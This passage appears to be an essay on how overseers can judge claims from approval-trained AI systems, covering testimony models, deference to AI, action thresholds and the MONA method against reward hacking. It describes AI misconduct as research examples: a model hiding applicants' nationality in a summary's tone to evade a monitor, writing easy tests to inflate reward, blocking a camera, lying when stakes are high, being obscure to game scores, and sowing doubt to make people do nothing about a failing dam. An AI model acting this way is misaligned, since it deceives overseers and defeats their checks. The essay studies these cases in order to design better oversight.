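This way of judging sources is risky with an AI system trained on approval. Suppose the system makes five unrelated claims, each of which the overseer thinks is 80% likely, and nobody checks them. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, the overseer's trust in the system rises from 90% to 99%. If the system then makes a claim that the overseer thought was 2% likely, the overseer's confidence in that claim rises to 79%, compared with 28% without the five earlier claims. This happens because the model assumes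 that an unreliable source speaks at random and so often says implausible things. A system that has learned what overseers believe can make plausible claims whether or not it is reliable, so the five claims should not have raised the overseer's trust.

Erik Olsson's rival model lets the listener consider that a source may be systematically wrong. Merdes and colleagues simulated listeners who each received ten reports from one source. Under either model, listeners who kept adjusting their trust by comparing reports with their own beliefs ended up hardly more accurate than those who fixed their trust at 66%. None of the listeners dealt well with a consistent liar, because they began by trusting it slightly and its reports then supported one another. Telling listeners how often such claims were true helped those using Olsson's model but did not solve the problem.

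*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) distinguishes this approach from outcome-based updating, in which people compare past claims with what turned out to be true. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model can replace a record of such comparisons. A developer who wants to know how far to trust a system should therefore check its claims, including some that nobody found suspicious.

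Several independent sources can make an odd claim more credible than an ordinary one. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose each witness to a crime is equally likely to be reliable or to pick a suspect at random. If one witness picks someone from a line-up of 10, that person has a 55% chance of being guilty, compared with 50.5% for a line-up of 100. If two witnesses independently pick the same person, the chance rises to 93% for the line-up of 10 and 99% for the line-up of 100. Each suspect in the larger line-up is less likely to be guilty at the outset, but two witnesses are also much less likely to pick the same person by accident.

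Agreement between two AI systems on a strange answer can be evidence that the answer is right, unless both learned the same mistake from the same text or overseers.

### Should an authority's word replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers have debated a version of this problem for human experts. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) discusses preemption, Linda Zagzebski's view that a person should replace their existing evidence with an authority's testimony instead of adding the testimony to it. Her view draws on Joseph Raz's work. The usual argument for preemption is that someone who is right less often than the authority will, on average, lose accuracy by overruling the authority.

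Lange, in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems have earned this kind of authority by proving reliable, but argues that the standard objections to preemption are stronger for AI because these systems are opaque and their authority reinforces itself. The objections are that people may defer uncritically, that the authority may become entrenched and its mistakes hard to correct, and that people's beliefs may no longer be based on the evidence that supported them. As an example of self-reinforcement, if an overseer sets their own reasons aside and then uses the system's answers to judge whether it is reliable, the system's errors will appear to confirm one another.

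Lange prefers a total evidence view, which treats the system's output as one reason to weigh among others. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend the idea that AI can be a source of epistemic authority against a critic who objects to comparing AI with human experts. They suggest that an AI system might be both a scientific instrument and an expert. The comparison with instruments is useful because people can test an instrument against known quantities without understanding how it works.

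The earlier table shows how much the choice between these views can matter. If a system is right on 95% of all questions, preemption gives its surprising claim a 95% chance of being true before the overseer reads the argument, while weighing the total evidence gives it 28%. The lower figure is better if the overseer's 2% estimate rests on real knowledge. If the 95% record covers only surprising claims, the two views nearly agree, because that record already accounts for the surprise.

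Overseers can learn how reliable their sense of absurdity is by recording which claims strike them as absurd and checking later whether those claims were true. If an overseer has called 50 claims absurd and 40 turned out to be true, they have no good reason to give the next such claim a 2% chance of being true. Most of the letter writers who rejected vos Savant's answer to the Monty Hall problem had never tested their intuition about closed doors in this way. An overseer whose sense of absurdity has usually been right should rely on it more.

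### How likely must a claim be before anyone acts on it?

Whether an overseer should act on a claim depends on what could be gained or lost, as well as on how likely the claim is to be right. Let *G* be the gain from acting if the claim is right and *L* the loss from acting if it is wrong, both compared with doing nothing. If the claim is right with probability *p*, acting gains *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *G*).

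| Loss if wrong, compared with gain if right | Probability needed | Act on a claim at 6%? | Act on a claim at 98%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One twentieth | 4.8% | Yes | Yes |
| Equal | 50% | No | Yes |
| 20 times | 95.2% | No | Yes |
| 100 times | 99.0% | No | No |

An overseer can therefore sensibly refuse to act on a claim they believe, or act on one they disbelieve, for example by running a cheap laboratory test of an unlikely drug.

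In the last row, testing the claim would usually be better than acting or giving up. Suppose a reliable test costs *C* and the overseer acts only if the claim passes. The average result is *pG* − *C*, so with *p* at 98%, the test is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.98*G*. Acting without a test would lose about 0.65*G* on average.

These thresholds hold only if a system is no more likely to be wrong when the stakes are high. A misaligned system might tell the truth about small matters and lie when lying would do the most damage. Suppose a mistake would do 20 times as much harm as a correct conclusion would do good. A chance of just over 3% that the system is lying would then lower the probability that its claim is true from 98% to below the threshold. The overseer would be right not to act on the claim, even if the system has an excellent record and they can find no fault in its argument.

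### Training a system to do only what people can foresee

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method meant to stop an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions, from learning strategies that people don't understand. The method is aimed at reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. When people can't understand a successful strategy, they can't tell whether it is brilliant or exploits a fault in the reward.

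MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose each action so as to maximise

reward now + expected rewards from later steps

MONA trains it to maximise

reward now + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. It must not depend on what happens afterwards. An early action that secretly sets up a trick therefore gets no extra approval if the trick succeeds. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer when the agent takes it.

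Farquhar and colleagues compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments. In the two that used language models, they gave both methods the same rewards for each step.

In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for tests that were correct and for code that passed them, but not for tests that covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. It earned high reward, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had kept back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward on the same measure but wrote better programs. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to program badly so it would have room to improve.

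In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to approve the loan. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, and the applicant's finances did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to hide the information in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. Nearly all its decisions were correct, but changing the nationality on the application greatly reduced its score. The MONA model scored about 70%, roughly the best possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

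The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score twice, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box as intended. Blocking the camera became more common when agents took more future steps into account. Agents needed to look further ahead to do well when errors were added to the overseer's forecasts, but even with large errors, some settings gave good results without camera blocking.

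Approval stopped protecting against reward hacking when it depended on outcomes. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision and the result of that decision determined the summary's approval, and the agent learned to signal nationality to the copy.

This is a problem for the hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues proposed. Farquhar and colleagues argue that forecasts are safer for future superhuman systems. Hindsight ratings make training depend less on the overseer's intuition, whereas MONA deliberately makes it depend more. Which is better depends on whether the greater danger is a good plan that people dismiss or a bad one that produces good measurements.

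### What restraint costs

Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained the ordinary way. It won't learn strategies that nobody understands, whether harmful or excellent. They say a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, for it to learn. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm, but recommended exploring it for much more capable ones.

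MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. An agent still earns approval by making each step look good, so it can learn to tell people what they already believe. If a correct step seems absurd, the overseer will score it low. The overseer can let the agent explain a step before scoring it, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this gives the agent more chances to mislead.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the third experiment using data Farquhar and colleagues had released, then replaced the ideal approval with approval from simple classifiers trained on examples. This is closer to what a developer would have in practice.

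| | Used the camera trick | Did the task as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval, released data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best new run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm the original contrast, but they don't come from a full repeat of the training. The agent in the third row avoided the trick but usually failed at the task. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and, as Heath notes, may have been too incompetent to cheat. The result therefore doesn't show whether MONA stays safe and useful when the approval is imperfect.

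### Can such an agent outdo its overseer?

An agent can outperform its overseer if the overseer is better at recognising good steps than at thinking of them. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this for the case where the approval for each step equals the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over immediately afterwards. If training works perfectly, the agent will earn at least as much as the expert, because it can use the expert's forecasts to compare every available step and will choose a better one whenever the expert would have overlooked it.

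The improvement has a limit. Suppose an agent can either stop with 0 points or sacrifice 1 point to continue. After the sacrifice, one unusual move would win 10 points, but the expert would never play it and would win nothing. The expert therefore values the sacrifice at −1, and the agent learns to stop. Ordinary reinforcement learning could find both moves and finish with 9 points.

Repeating the process could remove this limit. If some training games begin just after the sacrifice, the agent will learn the winning move there, because it earns the 10 points immediately. An overseer who studied those games could see that the sacrifice is worth 9 points and approve it in the next round. But the same process could uncover the trick in Camera Dropbox, where blocking the camera loses a little reward and makes a second score possible. The overseer would have to recognise the trick as cheating,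 though they would at least see the whole strategy before approving its first step.

What an agent can achieve also depends on who makes the forecasts. The most cautious overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better to ask whether the step would help if the agent continued, which allows plans the overseer couldn't carry out. A developer could also ask a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on what will happen. This would allow still more strategies, but traders might correctly predict a high reward without caring how the agent would get it. In the loan task, they could notice the hidden nationality and bet on success, and the overseer would then unknowingly reward the trick.

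### A third verdict

MONA restricts what an agent does, and a developer could restrict actions in this way without penalizing the system for surprising claims. People can investigate a claim that a sacrifice would work even if they can't see why, but if the system makes the sacrifice on its own, they may find out too late that it was wrong.

The threshold *L*/(*L* + *G*) likewise applies only to decisions about whether to act. When a mistake would lose 100 times what success would gain, an overseer should refuse to act on a claim that has a 98% chance of being right. If the developer records that refusal as "wrong", training will penalise an answer that was almost certainly correct. Similarly, a claim with a 6% chance of being right should not earn a reward for correctness just because trying it risked little.

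A third verdict, "not established", lets the overseer separate the decision about whether to act on a claim from the decision about how to treat it in training. The overseer uses it when they have found no flaw in the claim but don't have enough reason to accept it. Nobody acts on the claim, and the developer gives it a middling score or leaves it out of training.

In the earlier syllogism example, a correct but counterintuitive answer scored 0.53 on average, and a flawed argument for the conventional answer scored 0.67. Suppose that all overseers who refuse the correct answer admit they can't find a flaw and choose "not established", which scores *n*, and that all who refuse the flawed argument have found its flaw and still score it 0. The correct answer then averages 0.53 + 0.47*n*, which exceeds 0.67 once *n* is above about 0.30. Above that value, the incentive favors the correct answer,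 even though overseers are no more willing to believe it.

A system could exploit this score by being obscure. Suppose it doesn't know the answer. If it gives a clear but wrong argument, the overseer misses the flaw 30% of the time, so the system averages 0.30. If it writes something too tangled for anyone to follow, it always gets *n*. A value of *n* high enough to protect surprising truths would therefore also make a confusing argument score higher than a clear but wrong one.

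Checking some of the unresolved claims helps with both problems. Suppose *n* is 0.30 and the developer later settles a random tenth of these claims, changing each one's score to 1 if it was right or 0 if it was wrong. A correct but counterintuitive answer now averages 0.70, more than the 0.67 for the conventional one. A tangled wrong answer averages 0.27, less than the 0.30 for a clear one. For questions nobody can settle, the developer could give slightly more credit to a system that admits its claim is unproved, so that it gains nothing by hiding the lack of proof.

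The developer would also have to stop a system from resubmitting the same claim with new arguments until one passed. With three independent attempts, a false claim would get through 66% of the time, just as it would if the system could choose among three drafts.

Overseers could also misuse the "not established" verdict by choosing it whenever a conclusion makes them uncomfortable. A correct answer that stays "not established" forever helps people no more than a rejected one. The random checks would expose this habit. If most of the unresolved claims turned out to be right, the overseers' standard was too strict.

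A more serious danger is that a system might try to get people to do nothing. Suppose one AI system warns that a dam is about to fail, and another, which would benefit from keeping the reservoir full, raises enough doubts to make the overseer answer "not established". If emptying the reservoir unnecessarily would do 1 unit of harm and preventing a disaster would avoid 99, people should act on any warning with more than a 1% chance of being right. They should therefore act on a warning with a 6% chance, even though it is far from established. The overseer needs to report a probability along with the verdict, so that whoever decides what to do can weigh it against the possible harms.
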